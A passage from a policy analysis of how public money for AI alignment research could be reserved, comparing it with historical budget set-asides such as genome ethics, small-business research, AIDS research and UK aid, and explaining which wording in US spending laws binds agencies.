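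| Safety money | Compared with | Ratio | Main problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026: up to $10 million | NIST's main research account: $1,249 million | 0.8% | Most of the account has nothing to do with AI |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026: up to $10 million | NIST's AI work: $56 million | 18% | NIST mostly measures AI and writes standards for it |
| CAISI, 2027 request: $27 million | NIST's AI work, 2027 request: $73 million | 37% | The same |
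| CAISI, fiscal 2026: up to $10 million | Pentagon AI infrastructure, 2027 request: $46 billion | 0.02% | A yearly testing budget against a request for infrastructure |
| CAISI, 2027 request: $27 million | Pentagon AI infrastructure, 2027 request: $46 billion | 0.06% | The same, though both are requests for one year |
| UK Alignment Project: £27 million | UK AI Research Resource: £300 million | 9% | Separate budgets, and part of the £27 million is private |

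The 0.02% figure is the one people are most likely to quote, but it can mislead. The $10 million is a yearly testing budget that Congress has already approved, while the $46 billion is a request for buildings and equipment that would last for years, and Congress may never approve it. The two amounts also belong to different departments, so the Pentagon did not choose to spend 0.02% on safety.

Spreading the infrastructure's cost over an assumed five-year life partly corrects for this. The cost is then $9.2 billion a year, of which CAISI's present budget is about 0.1% and the requested $27 million about 0.3%. Any safety spending elsewhere in the defense budget would raise the ratio, and counting only alignment research would lower it, perhaps nearly to zero. The government would have to be spending $460 million a year on safety for the ratio to reach 5%. Some safety spending could be in programs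 that don't mention safety, but it seems unlikely that so much would be overlooked.

The 37% is just as misleading in the other direction, because an official could use it to claim that NIST will soon exceed the one third that Bengio and his colleagues asked for. Their proposal was about organizations that make AI more powerful, and NIST isn't developing a frontier model for its safety work to balance.

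None of these sums is a fixed share of government AI spending. H.R. 9363 would authorize the same $20 million in 2032 as in 2027, however much the government spends on AI by then, and Britain's fund has grown when contributors added to it. Some other country or a smaller program may reserve a percentage for alignment research, but neither CAISI's budget nor the Alignment Project is set that way.

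## How have fixed shares fared in other public programs?

Governments have reserved shares of public money for many purposes, with mixed results. Two American reserves, one for research on the ethics of genetics and one for small businesses, are still in law after more than 30 years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, reserved about 10% of its budget for AIDS research until 2015. Britain has a legal duty to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but its government plans to spend about 0.3% in 2027. Nanotechnology safety research never had a fixed share, but it is a useful comparison because auditors checked how much of the official safety spending was really about safety.

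### Five percent for the ethics of the genome

The Human Genome Project sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. James Watson, who led NIH's part of it in the early years, set aside money to study its ethical, legal and social consequences, at first about 3% of the budget. Congress wrote a larger share into law on June 10, 1993, according to the notes to 42 U.S.C. § 287c. The provision, now in another section of Title 42, requires the director of NIH's genome institute to make available "not less than 5 percent" of the institute's appropriation for this work.

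The 5% is calculated from the appropriation, which Congress publishes, so its base is unusually hard to manipulate. The institute can't shrink the amount reserved by reclassifying a laboratory as construction or by counting only some of its grants.

The law also waives the floor in any year when the director certifies to a House committee and a Senate committee that too few proposals meet NIH's standards. This addresses the worry that a reserve will outgrow the supply of competent researchers, and it requires the director to admit the shortage to Congress. But the waiver removes the whole floor, so a director who had enough good proposals for 4% could certify a shortage and have no minimum to meet that year. A better clause would lower the floor to whatever the good proposals cost.

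The program spent its money on grants, which produced research papers and trained people in a field that had barely existed. The usual criticism is that little of this work influenced policy. The U.S. Code helps explain why. It makes the institute responsible for "reviewing and funding proposals" on ethical and legal issues, including patents, but that provision doesn't require anyone to respond to the findings. A grant to study genetic discrimination gave a law professor no power to delay sequencing or make a committee hold a hearing.

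In 2008 Congress banned genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers. Researchers with grants from the program had studied the problem for years, but patients' groups had also lobbied for the law, so it's hard to say how much the research contributed.

The program had outside advisers, though they reported to the institute's own advisory council. The ELSI Research Advisors began work in 2000, and their *Report to the National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research* (2005) describes how they helped plan an article on the future of genomics and helped the program shape new initiatives. This work influenced what the institute studied next. An alignment reserve that paid only for outside grants could likewise produce good papers that the people training the model never have to use.

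The 5% share has outlasted the project it was meant for. Scientists completed the sequence in 2003, and in 2007 Congress moved the provision to a new section of the law, keeping its references to "the genome project". The provision doesn't need to be renewed, so it stays in force unless Congress repeals it.

### The small-business shares

Since 1982, the Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR) has required federal agencies with large research budgets to spend part of those budgets on small companies. A sister program, Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), helps small companies bring university and federal research to market. The Congressional Research Service (2014) reported that a 1992 law created STTR, and that 11 agencies took part in SBIR and five in STTR.

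Agencies that spend more than $100 million a year on extramural research, which is research done by people outside the government, must now set aside 3.2% of that budget for small companies through SBIR. Those that spend more than $1 billion must also set aside 0.45% through STTR. An agency with a $2 billion extramural research budget therefore sets aside $64 million for SBIR and $9 million for STTR.

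These reserves have grown. The SBIR share was 2.5% when GAO reviewed it in *Federal Research* (1998). By April 2026, SBIR and STTR had put more than $81 billion into over 34,000 small businesses, according to the Small Business Administration's *Administrator Loeffler Applauds SBIR-STTR Reauthorization* (2026).

GAO has checked compliance repeatedly, as required by a 2011 law. Its report titles show slow progress. *Small Business Research Programs* (2014) concluded that more guidance and oversight were needed, the 2015 report found that challenges remained in meeting the spending requirements, and the 2016 report found that compliance had improved but some challenges remained.

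For fiscal year 2015, nine of the 11 SBIR agencies gave GAO the data it needed. Eight of the nine had spent the required share, according to a summary of that year's review. All four STTR agencies that sent data had met their requirement. GAO could not judge the Environmental Protection Agency or the Defense Department. The gap is large because the Defense Department funds more research than any other part of the government.

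Most of the trouble concerned the total from which agencies calculate the share. The law uses the money that an agency obligates during the year, but the Defense Department reported its appropriations instead, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy. If an agency receives $10 billion for outside research and obligates $9 billion of it by September, its 3.2% share is $320 million based on appropriations and $288 million based on obligations. If it spent $300 million on small companies, it would fall short of the requirement based on appropriations but exceed the one based on obligations.

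Timing makes this harder because agencies don't know how much they have obligated until the year is over. They have to work from an estimate, and a contract that slips from September to October can leave an agency below the required share even if it tried in good faith to comply. SSTI lists both problems. Some officials told GAO in 1998 that agencies were interpreting the extramural budget differently, so the confusion lasted at least 17 years.

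GAO also examined the effect of basing the share on agencies' total research budgets. It concluded that the required amounts would rise, especially at agencies that do much of their research themselves, and that more agencies would pass the threshold. If an AGI project staffed by government employees in government buildings used the small-business formula for an alignment reserve, most of its research might not count toward the total used to calculate the reserve, and the reserve could be tiny.

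Running the reserve also costs money, but GAO could not work out the total because agencies generally don't track their administrative costs for the two programs and don't have to.

The authority for both programs then expired on September 30, 2025, while Congress was still negotiating a renewal, and agencies stopped making new awards for six months. President Trump signed the renewal on April 13, 2026, and it lasts until September 30, 2031. Mondaq's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* explains that agencies may spend program money left over from fiscal 2026 on the same programs in fiscal 2027. This protected the money, but a ten-person company expecting an award in October may have been unable to pay its staff until April. An alignment team that depended on new awards would have had the same difficulty.

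The renewal also tried to fix a side effect of having a reserve. Some companies have allegedly become "SBIR mills", which win award after award. From fiscal 2027, each agency will limit how many proposals one company can submit. The law also allows larger awards, of up to $30 million, for companies that find matching funds, but an agency can't spend more than 0.5% of its outside research budget on them. At that limit, these larger awards would take about a sixth of the SBIR money. A large alignment reserve would probably also attract companies that specialize in winning reserved money, including some that are better at writing proposals than at alignment research.

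### Ten percent for AIDS

In the early 1990s Congress and NIH informally agreed that AIDS research should grow in step with NIH's whole budget, which kept it at about 10% of the total. AIDS was then nearly always fatal, and patients typically lived less than a year, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS*. Congress never made the rule a statute but renewed it through instructions in the yearly budget documents, and by 2015 it provided $3 billion a year for AIDS research.

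The agreement lasted about 25 years. It ended after three kinds of problems built up, according to a news report on the website of KNUST, a university in Ghana.

Each of the institutes that make up NIH had to spend an AIDS allocation every year. Some stretched the definition of HIV research to use up the money, and others accepted weaker projects. An institute for eye diseases, for example, might have had more AIDS money than good proposals about AIDS and the eye. Returning the money would have helped no one at the institute, so its managers would have had a reason to fund doubtful projects.

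Other patient groups also began to object. Heart disease and Alzheimer's kill many more Americans than AIDS does, and members of Congress asked why AIDS got so much more money per death. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *What does a disease deserve?* (2015) reports that NIH's director, Francis Collins, told one of them that the agency was ready to abandon the 10% share.

In a letter to two senators, Treatment Action Group (2015), an AIDS research advocacy organization, disputed several statements that Senator Bill Cassidy had made about AIDS funding at a hearing that October. It warned that his errors would undermine NIH's work on setting priorities if people took them for fact.

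Cutting a reserve when its subject causes less harm can penalize a field for succeeding. AIDS, for example, kills fewer Americans than it once did partly because research produced effective drugs. But a share that never responds to falling deaths will eventually be too large. Alignment research would face a stronger version of this dispute because, if it worked, the accidents it prevented would never appear in any statistics, and a senator could reasonably ask what the program had achieved.

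Formally ending the 10% share for AIDS research required no repeal. In 2014 Congress left out its usual instruction to keep the share, and in December 2015 NIH announced that it would no longer reserve a fixed share. Treatment Action Group's *Countering Threats to AIDS Research at NIH* (2016) called the loss of Congress's instruction alarming.

AIDS research kept its $3 billion at first when NIH dropped the rule. KFF's *NIH Announces Plans To Drop 10% Budget Set-Aside For HIV/AIDS Research* reports that NIH planned to redirect $65 million of its AIDS grants that year, about 2% of the total, toward ending the epidemic. Advocates worried more about losing a guaranteed share of future increases. If NIH's budget of roughly $30 billion rose by 5%, the old rule would have given AIDS research another $150 million, but now none of that was guaranteed.

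NIH tightened its definition at about the same time. Its Office of AIDS Research tracked the money by institute and had a working group review the projects. NIH's *Update on the Office of AIDS Research* sorts uses of the AIDS money into high, medium and low priorities. The top group includes vaccines, better treatments, a cure, and the other illnesses that people with HIV develop. Collins's *Statement on NIH Efforts to Focus Research to End the AIDS Pandemic* said that, from fiscal 2016, new measures would help ensure that only projects in the high-priority areas were considered for AIDS money. If NIH had done this ten years earlier, critics would have had less to complain about, though the comparison with heart disease would have remained.

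### Nanotechnology safety, counted twice

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter. The US government coordinates nanotechnology research through the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The Congressional Research Service (2009) described concerns in the 2000s that the new particles might harm workers, consumers and the environment. Congress did not set a percentage of funding for studying these risks, but the initiative reported how much its member agencies spent on this research.

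Senators did not trust the reports. A Senate committee and caucus wrote to GAO that they were "extremely concerned" that safety was not getting enough attention, and complained that they could not tell how much money safety received, according to *Senate Requests GAO Review of NNI* by Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that works on chemical regulation.

For fiscal year 2006, the initiative reported $37.7 million of research primarily on environmental, health and safety risks, or 3% of its $1.3 billion. In *Nanotechnology* (2008), GAO reviewed the 119 projects that five agencies had put in this category and found that 22 of them, with about 20% of the category's funding, were not about whether nanotechnology is dangerous. Without those projects, safety research comes to around $30 million, or 2.3% of the initiative's total.

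Many of the 22 projects used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. They were about safety in a sense, but the dangers they studied came from sources other than nanotechnology. The same confusion could easily arise in AI programs. An official might well count a project that uses AI to find contaminated food as AI safety research, alongside a study of whether AI systems deceive people.

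GAO attributed the errors to the reporting system. The forms had no good place for such projects, and agencies had no guidance on how to divide a project that served several purposes. This is more worrying than fraud would be, because it means a program can unintentionally overstate its safety spending by a quarter.

Reported spending then grew from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010, or about 5% of nanotechnology funding. But for 18% of the 2010 projects that GAO examined, it was unclear whether they were primarily about risk. GAO's earlier review had found almost the same proportion of doubtful projects, although the two reviews were not identical. The agencies still lacked detailed guidance and did not always report comparable figures.

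This case is some evidence against needing a floor. Spending on safety more than doubled in four years without a required percentage, even after removing a fifth of the money from both years. Senators and auditors were asking about the spending during that time. A 3% floor in 2006 might have slowed this growth by giving agencies a number to stop at. However, 5% is a small share, and nobody knows whether the share would have risen without the senators' letter.

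### Britain's 0.7% of national income

The British aid target has a stronger legal basis than the AIDS share had, but the government has abandoned it in practice. The target dates from 1970, when the UN General Assembly recommended that rich countries give 0.7% of their gross national income in aid. *Management of the official development assistance spending target*, a 2026 review by the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), Britain's aid watchdog, explains that the figure came from a model of how much investment poor countries needed. The model is now out of date, but the 0.7% target remains. Britain reached it in 2013 and made it law in 2015.

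The UK's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* requires a minister to ensure that Britain meets its aid target every year. If Britain misses it, the minister must explain why in a statement to Parliament and describe any steps toward meeting it the following year. The statement may refer to economic circumstances, public finances or events abroad, which covers nearly every reason a government could have. The Act rules out any other way to hold the minister to account, and provides that missing the target "does not affect the lawfulness of anything done".

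Britain met the 0.7% aid target every year from 2013 to 2020. The government then cut aid to 0.5% from 2021, as a temporary response to the pandemic. In February 2025 a different government announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defense, although the law still requires 0.7%.

The figures below are from *Statistics on International Development* (2026), published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), the ministry responsible for most UK aid. The 2025 figures are provisional.

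| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aid | £14.1 billion | £13.0 billion |
| Aid as a share of national income | 0.50% | 0.43% |
| Shortfall from 0.7% | £5.7 billion | £8.1 billion |
| Share of aid spent on refugees inside Britain | 20.1% | 18.3% |
| Aid without those refugee costs, as a share of national income | 0.40% | 0.35% |

Newer statistics put the 2025 ratio slightly higher, at 0.44%, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK Cuts Aid To Poorest Nations By £118 Million*.

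The Act demands little, since the minister's statement for 2024 was enough to meet the government's duty to report on a shortfall of several billion pounds. In the UK Parliament's *0.7 per cent of GNI on ODA target 2024* (2025), the government told both houses that "fiscal circumstances did not allow" it to return to 0.7%. It said it would do so once it no longer borrowed for day-to-day spending and its underlying debt was falling, and that forecasts showed neither condition would be met in this Parliament. It cited its efforts to grow the economy as steps toward the target.

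Even when Britain hit the target, the way it did so caused damage. The 0.7% was written as a minimum, but governments also treated it as a maximum, so spending had to match it almost exactly. The target depended on national income, which nobody knows for certain until after the year ends, so the foreign ministry cut or added payments every December to hit it. ICAI found that this worked reasonably well while budgets were predictable, but badly once the pandemic made national income hard to forecast.

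Refugee costs made the problem worse. International rules let donors count as aid some of the cost of supporting asylum seekers at home during their first year, and ICAI found that Britain consistently chose the most expansive way of counting it. These costs reached 28% of the aid budget in 2023. If the Home Office spent an extra £100 million on asylum hotels, the foreign ministry had to cut £100 million from spending overseas, so the Home Office had little reason to economize. A reserve that pays for both AI monitoring and alignment research could fail in the same way.

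The government has since given the foreign ministry a fixed budget in cash. A minister told a member of Parliament in November 2026 that this makes planning easier, and that aid may come out above or below 0.3% in any year (UK Parliament, *Development Aid*, 2026). The 0.3% is therefore a planning figure and barely a target. The Center for Global Development's *Will the UK Miss Its Much-Reduced Aid Target?* estimates that aid will fall £412 million short of it in 2027. Earlier in 2026, another minister would not promise to keep aid at 0.3% until the end of the current spending plans (Wingate, *Minister declines to commit to maintaining slashed level of aid spending*).

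The cash budget is probably better for anyone running a health program in Malawi, but it removes what remained of the link to national income that the 0.7% target was meant to create.

American aid had no such target. The Independent's *UK foreign aid cuts to be deeper than Trump’s slashing of US* cites an estimate that British aid will fall by about 27% between 2024–25 and 2026–27, against 23% for American aid. Congress resisted some of the deepest cuts that President Trump proposed, while British members of Parliament put up little resistance. The two countries measure aid differently, so the four-point gap means little, but Britain's legal target made no visible difference.

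### Which reserves lasted

| Program | Legal form | Share | Amount | Who checked | How it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome ethics | Statute since 1993, with no expiry date | About 3%, then at least 5% of the genome institute's appropriation | At least $5 million per $100 million appropriated | The institute, with outside advisers | In force |
| Small-business research | Statute that Congress must renew | 3.2% and 0.45% of outside research | Over $81 billion since 1982 | GAO | In force until 2031, after a six-month lapse |
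| AIDS research | Informal agreement and yearly instructions from Congress | About 10% of NIH's budget | $3 billion in 2015 | NIH's AIDS office | Dropped in 2015 |
| Nanotechnology safety | No required share | 3% in 2006 and about 5% in 2010, as reported | $37.7 million in 2006, of which about 20% was misclassified; $90 million in 2010 | GAO | Never had a floor |
| UK aid | Statute without a penalty | 0.7% of national income | £13.0 billion in 2025 | ICAI, official statisticians and Parliament | 0.43% in 2025, heading for about 0.3% |

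Both surviving reserves are in statutes that tell agencies to spend the money and don't offer a written excuse as an alternative. The British target was in a statute too, so being in a law was not enough. (American law has its own rules on which words bind an agency.)

Whether a share lasted also depended on what happened when politicians did nothing. The genome share continues if Congress ignores it. The AIDS share needed a new instruction from Congress every year, and it weakened as soon as Congress left the instruction out. The small-business programs stop when their authority expires. That has now happened, but they had enough supporters to be revived, and the chairs of the House and Senate small-business committees pushed the renewal through. Alignment research has no committee of its own. Most people who benefit from British aid live abroad and can't vote in Britain to protect it. The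 public would be similarly unable to defend alignment research with its votes if it didn't know what the research was for.

A share's size may also affect whether it lasts. Of the shares that survived, the genome share is 5% of one institute's budget, and the two small-business shares together are less than 4% of outside research. The AIDS share was twice the genome share and came from a budget that every other disease was competing for, and British aid was large enough that cutting it could help pay for defense. Advocates want much larger shares for AI: a fifth, which is four times the genome share, or a third, which is more than nine times the two small-business shares combined. None of these programs reserved that large a share, so they don't show that one can last.

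Auditing doesn't seem to explain why some fixed shares lasted. Britain's aid had a watchdog, official statistics and a yearly report to Parliament, and ministers cut it anyway, while the genome share lasted with much lighter checks. Auditors could tell Congress whether money was spent as intended, but they couldn't create support for keeping a share. They did help to find misclassified nanotechnology projects and to get agencies closer to meeting the small-business share.

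These conclusions are weak because they rest on so few cases. Without nanotechnology, which had no floor, there are four reserves, two of which survived. A feature that applies to two of the four at random has a one in six chance of matching the two survivors, because there are six possible pairs. Someone who checks ten such features should expect one or two to match by luck, and it would be easy to list ten, starting with the country, the decade, the size and the party in power. Several plausible causes also overlap. Both survivors are American, both are fairly small, and both are in statutes with real requirements, so it is impossible to tell from these cases which of these features helped them survive.

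The selection is also biased toward well-known programs that lasted long enough for people to write about them. A reserve that an agency quietly dropped after one year would leave few records, so the true failure rate is probably higher than two in four.

How long a share lasts also doesn't show how much it achieved. The genome share still exists, though its critics doubt that it changed much. The AIDS share has ended, but it supported AIDS research for about 25 years, and Treatment Action Group credits that research with groundbreaking drugs and new ways to prevent infection. An advocate of alignment research should prefer the AIDS share's result, especially for a project that is expected to finish in four years and needs its reserve only until then.

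A more serious difference is that most of these reserves never threatened the main program. A study of genetic privacy didn't slow down the sequencing machines, and an award to a small company didn't stop the Navy from building a ship. Alignment researchers might find that a model is unsafe and ask for a delay, which gives the project's director a reason to underfund them. Agencies paying for small-business research never had such a reason. Nanotechnology safety is the closest of the five cases, since its researchers could have found reasons to keep a product off the market. It is also the one case with no set minimum, and about a fifth of its reported safety money turned out to be for something else.

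## Which words in a spending law bind an agency to fund alignment research?

An agency must obey the text of a spending law, but it can legally disregard almost everything else Congress writes about the money, including most of what Congress wrote about AI for fiscal 2026.

The standard guide is GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), which draws on more than a century of rulings. GAO has since replaced the opening chapters but not the ones on amounts and time limits. The central rule is that a restriction on a lump sum, an appropriation that covers more than one purpose, binds the agency only if it is in the appropriation act or another statute. Restrictions that appear only in the agency's budget request or in committee reports don't bind it.

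Congress used to write much narrower appropriations. For fiscal 1905 it gave the Justice Department $3,000 specifically for stationery, and for 2005 it gave the department $124.1 million for administrative expenses in general. Some members disliked the change. In 1935 Senator Arthur Vandenberg jokingly proposed a two-section bill that would give the president $4.88 billion to use as he pleased and fine "anybody who does not like it" $1,000.

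The table ranks eight ways of funding alignment research, from easiest to hardest for an agency to escape. The $2 billion is a fifth of the hypothetical $10 billion program.

| Wording | What the agency must do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lump sum that doesn't mention alignment | Stay within the total and the account's purposes | Spend nothing on alignment research |
| Instruction in a committee report or explanatory statement | Nothing, legally | Ignore it and face the committee next year |
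| Line in a committee table | Nothing, unless the law adopts the table | Ignore it and face the committee next year |
| "Up to $2 billion", in the law | Spend no more than $2 billion on alignment | Spend nothing on it |
| "Not less than $2 billion" | Keep at least $2 billion for alignment | Spend more, and choose the projects |
| "$2 billion shall be available only for" | Use that money for nothing else | Possibly leave some of it unspent |
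| Separate account | Find authority in law before transferring money in or out | Choose among the account's purposes |
| Permanent funding | Follow the fund's own wording every year | Use whatever freedom that wording leaves |

### Lincoln v. Vigil

A Supreme Court case about a children's health program shows how little protection a lump sum gives the programs it funds. In 1978 the Indian Health Service took about $292,000 from its yearly lump sum to start a pilot project that diagnosed disabled Native American children in the Southwest and planned their treatment. According to the Court's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the agency repeatedly told Congress about the program, and a House committee wrote that it was "pleased to hear of the continued success". But no appropriation act ever mentioned the program.

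In August 1985, when the program was serving 426 children, the agency ended its clinical services and reassigned the staff as consultants to a nationwide effort. The children sued and won in two lower courts. In Lincoln v. Vigil (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. It held that the law leaves the division of a lump sum to the agency, so courts can't review that decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies. It also held that the agency didn't have to invite public comments before closing the program. The Court did not rule out constitutional claims. It noted that Congress had restricted this agency's lump sums when it wanted to, for example by limiting new leases.

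An alignment program with the same kind of funding could end in the same way. Suppose the Commerce Department sets up an alignment laboratory at NIST and pays for it from the main research account, whose text doesn't mention AI. Officials testify about the laboratory every spring, and committees praise it. In the fifth year the department could close it and spend the money on measuring semiconductors. The researchers might have excellent evidence that this was a mistake, but a court would not consider it. (The department would need to spend the money on some other authorized purpose, because refusing to spend it raises separate legal problems.)

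A law requiring the laboratory to do certain work would help, because the Court said that agencies can't simply disregard their statutory duties. H.R. 9363, the bill to put CAISI into law, could therefore protect some of the center's work even if Congress never provided the $20 million a year. It would do less for alignment research, which it hardly mentions.

Lawrence (2024), writing in the Washington University Law Review, argues that the ruling has no historical basis. The Court relied on a tradition of refusing to review how agencies divide lump sums. Lawrence found no such tradition before the case, and reports that the government's lawyer first explicitly claimed one in rebuttal at oral argument. The idea had some precedent, since an appeals court had refused to review a similar decision in 1984, but a single ruling doesn't establish a tradition. A later Court could use this history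 to narrow the rule, but anyone drafting a reserve now should assume that it stands.

### When report language binds

Committee reports are often worded like orders. COSSA quotes a House report for fiscal 2027 that "directs" the National Science Foundation to pause new policies on public access to research until the White House science office has had time to repeal a 2022 memo. The explanatory statement for fiscal 2026 had already called for that repeal, but the memo was evidently still in force months later.

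GAO's leading ruling on such orders, from 1975, concerned a Navy fighter jet. The report on that year's defense appropriation provided $20 million for the jet on the condition that the Navy adapt the fighter the Air Force had chosen. The Navy instead picked an unrelated aircraft from McDonnell Douglas, and LTV, a competitor, protested. GAO ruled that the Navy had broken no law because the act itself gave the Navy slightly over $3 billion for research and development without the condition.

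An agency can also spend more than a report provides. In fiscal 1974 the Navy spent over $11 million on Project Sanguine, a system for sending messages to submarines, although the committees had agreed on $8.3 million. GAO again found no violation.

An agency that ignores a committee report still faces political consequences. GAO quotes the budget scholar Allen Schick, who observes that the agency will need money from the same committees in less than a year, and that the committees can turn an ignored instruction into law. This threat is serious for an agency that expects to exist for decades, but less so for the director of an AGI project who expects to finish in 18 months.

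Report language becomes binding when a law adopts it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), the 2027 draft bill that covers NIST and related agencies, would do this for $357,765,000 in economic development money. The money must go to the purposes "and in the amounts specified in the table" in the explanatory statement, so each amount in the table would bind the agency if the bill were enacted with that language. A law can also adopt a report more loosely. An act for fiscal 2003 required the housing department to divide its money for salaries and expenses as the report specified, but allowed it to change the division by notifying the committees.

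Binding words can also go in an authorization act. According to GAO, if Congress provides a lump sum under an authorization that contains floors or ceilings, these apply as if they were in the appropriation. Advocates who can't persuade the appropriations committees could therefore ask the committee that writes the program's authorization to include a floor. The authorization would need words such as "not less than", which H.R. 9363's authorization lacks.

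Reports can also help settle what unclear words in a law mean. Suppose an act reserves $2 billion for "alignment research" without defining the term, and the explanatory statement says that routine monitoring doesn't count. GAO or a court could use the statement to interpret the term, but not to add a reserve that the act left out.

### Ceilings, floors and separate accounts

"Up to", "not to exceed" and "not more than" all set ceilings. When Congress let the State Department give "not more than" $34 million to the United Nations Population Fund, GAO concluded in 2002 that the law did not require the department to give anything. A ceiling on alignment research is arguably worse than no mention of it, because the agency can't exceed the ceiling if its models start to behave dangerously, as it could with an unrestricted lump sum. CAISI's "up to $10 million" appears only in the explanatory statement,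 so under GAO's rule it wouldn't by itself stop NIST from giving the center more. NIST would still be unwise to do so without asking the committees.

"Not less than" is the clearest way to set a minimum. The agency may spend more than the stated amount on the purpose, but it can't spend any of that amount on anything else. Without those words, "for alignment research, $2 billion" sets a maximum.

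"Shall be available only for" has a less certain meaning than "not less than", though it sounds stronger. GAO presumes that such wording sets both a floor and a ceiling, unless Congress clearly meant something else. In 1991, however, the US Claims Court considered $45 million that was "available only for" a Navy project called RACER. The court thought Congress might have meant only that the Navy would lose whatever it didn't spend on RACER, not that it had to spend it all. A director who disliked alignment research could use that reading to leave a reserve unspent. "Not less than" is probably the better choice for a reserve, since its meaning is settled and it allows spending to grow.

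However, a floor protects only the category it names. In 1976 GAO ruled on an act that reserved $244.3 million for a nuclear-powered frigate program. Committee reports had divided the money between two ships, with $152 million for one and about $92 million for the other. GAO held that the whole amount was legally available for the first ship. Similarly, if an act reserved $2 billion for "AI safety" and the explanatory statement assigned $1.5 billion of that to alignment research, the program could spend all $2 billion on security and product testing.

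A separate account gives the reserve its own heading in the spending law. Managers of a training run then can't use alignment money to cover an overspend unless a law allows the transfer. If they commit more than their own account holds, they violate the Antideficiency Act, which carries civil and criminal penalties. But a separate account that covers several purposes is itself a lump sum, so its heading has to be narrow.

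Permanent funding provides money every year without a new vote. It would spare an alignment team the yearly budget fight, though Congress could still repeal it. It also wouldn't cure a vague purpose, because a permanent fund for "AI research" could legally spend nothing on alignment. (The 5% rule for genome ethics is permanent, but it applies to money that Congress still provides each year.)

A signed contract gives outside researchers more protection than a promised budget. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay Indian tribes what it owed them under contracts, even though the responsible agency had allocated the money to other needs. A university with a signed contract for alignment research could rely on the same principle. A team of government employees usually couldn't, because it has no contract with its employer.

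### How Congress has written its AI provisions

Congress can write binding amounts into a spending bill. The Senate's 2027 draft again requires that "not less than $16,400,000" go to enforcing trade duties on Chinese goods. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill *Making appropriations for the Departments of Transportation, and Housing and Urban Development* (2026) divides $202 million among named offices in its text, including $1,374,000 for the immediate office of the deputy transportation secretary.

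The wording on AI is much weaker. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* with the bill that covers NIST. In the overview, the committee says its recommendation "supports initiatives" in quantum science, AI, weather research and other fields at three agencies, including NIST. Neither the overview nor the committee's summary of the bill names CAISI or gives an amount for AI research. Even in the law itself, a statement that Congress "supports" AI research wouldn't oblige NIST to do any.

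For fiscal 2026 Congress was more specific about AI but put the specifics in the explanatory statement. Federal Budget IQ quotes the floor for NIST's AI research and the ceiling for CAISI, which would bind NIST if they were in the law. According to its *FY26 CJS Senate Bill Summary*, the Senate Appropriations Committee did use the text of its 2026 bill to place a requirement on another NIST program, the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small manufacturers.

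Other departments show the same pattern. Mondaq lists 11 AI provisions in the five-bill package that Congress passed in February 2026, and ten are in explanatory statements. Most are requests for a report, a briefing or guidance. Only two specify a dollar amount, and the larger is $135 million for a data science office at NIH. The one provision in the law itself requires GAO to study wearable medical devices, including what AI could add to them.

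The difference is easy to overlook because official documents call both kinds of figure "enacted". In a July 2026 briefing, for example, the House Science Committee took the "enacted" amounts for the White House science office from the explanatory statement.

It can be reasonable to leave amounts out of the law, because a figure that Congress writes in January may be wrong by June, especially in AI. GAO has also said in its rulings that Congress often wants agencies to have this freedom. Leaving the amount to the agency works when the agency and the committee want roughly the same thing. But an alignment reserve exists for the times when the people running the program would rather spend the money elsewhere, so it needs stronger wording than most research does.

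### One reserve, written four ways

Suppose in June the imaginary program's training run is $1.5 billion over budget, and the director wants to take the money from alignment research. Or suppose the alignment team has found a serious fault and needs $2.5 billion instead of $2 billion. The next table shows what the director could legally do in each case if no other provision limited how money could be moved.

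| Text | Take $1.5 billion for training? | Give alignment $2.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Act: "For the AGI Project, $10,000,000,000." Statement: "The Committee directs the Project to spend $2,000,000,000 on alignment research." | Yes | Yes |
| Act: "For the AGI Project, $10,000,000,000, of which up to $2,000,000,000 may be used for alignment research." | Yes | No |
| Act: "For the AGI Project, $10,000,000,000, of which not less than $2,000,000,000 shall be for alignment research." | No | Yes |
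| Act, under two headings: "For alignment research, $2,000,000,000." "For all other expenses of the AGI Project, $8,000,000,000." | No, unless a law allows the transfer | No, unless a law allows the transfer |

Only the "not less than" version prevents the cut and also allows the increase. But the director still controls the money and could try to meet the floor by relabeling ordinary training as alignment research. A separate account with its own manager makes this harder. Congress could combine the advantages by creating a separate account and allowing transfers into it but not out of it. With either version, the act itself should also define alignment research.

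### Percentages and expiry dates

A percentage floor might reserve "not less than 20 percent of the amounts made available under this heading" for alignment research. The phrase "under this heading" limits the calculation to one account. If Congress pays for the chips under a separate heading for construction, that money isn't part of the total used to calculate the 20 percent.

Percentages and fixed amounts also respond differently to budget cuts. If Congress cut the program from $10 billion to $6 billion, a $2 billion floor would guarantee alignment research a third of the budget, while a 20% floor would fall to $1.2 billion. A law could require whichever is greater, which would keep the reserve from shrinking in dollars when the budget is cut or as a share when the budget grows. A percentage is also easier to put in a permanent law, since nobody has to update it every year.

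How long the money is available also matters. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2004), the manual's earlier volume, explains that an agency can commit time-limited money only within the period the law sets, although it can pay for those commitments later. In the Senate's 2027 draft, most of the $590 million for the International Trade Administration is available for one year, but $102 million is available until September 30, 2028, and the economic development money has no end date.

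Funds that expire after one year suit alignment research badly, since a team may have to wait for a new model before it can run its most important experiments. But an expiration date also sets a deadline for meeting the spending floor. If the $2 billion never expires, a director who has spent none of it by September can say that it is still reserved. Funds that last two or three years would give the team some flexibility without letting the director postpone the work indefinitely.

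### New programs under a continuing resolution

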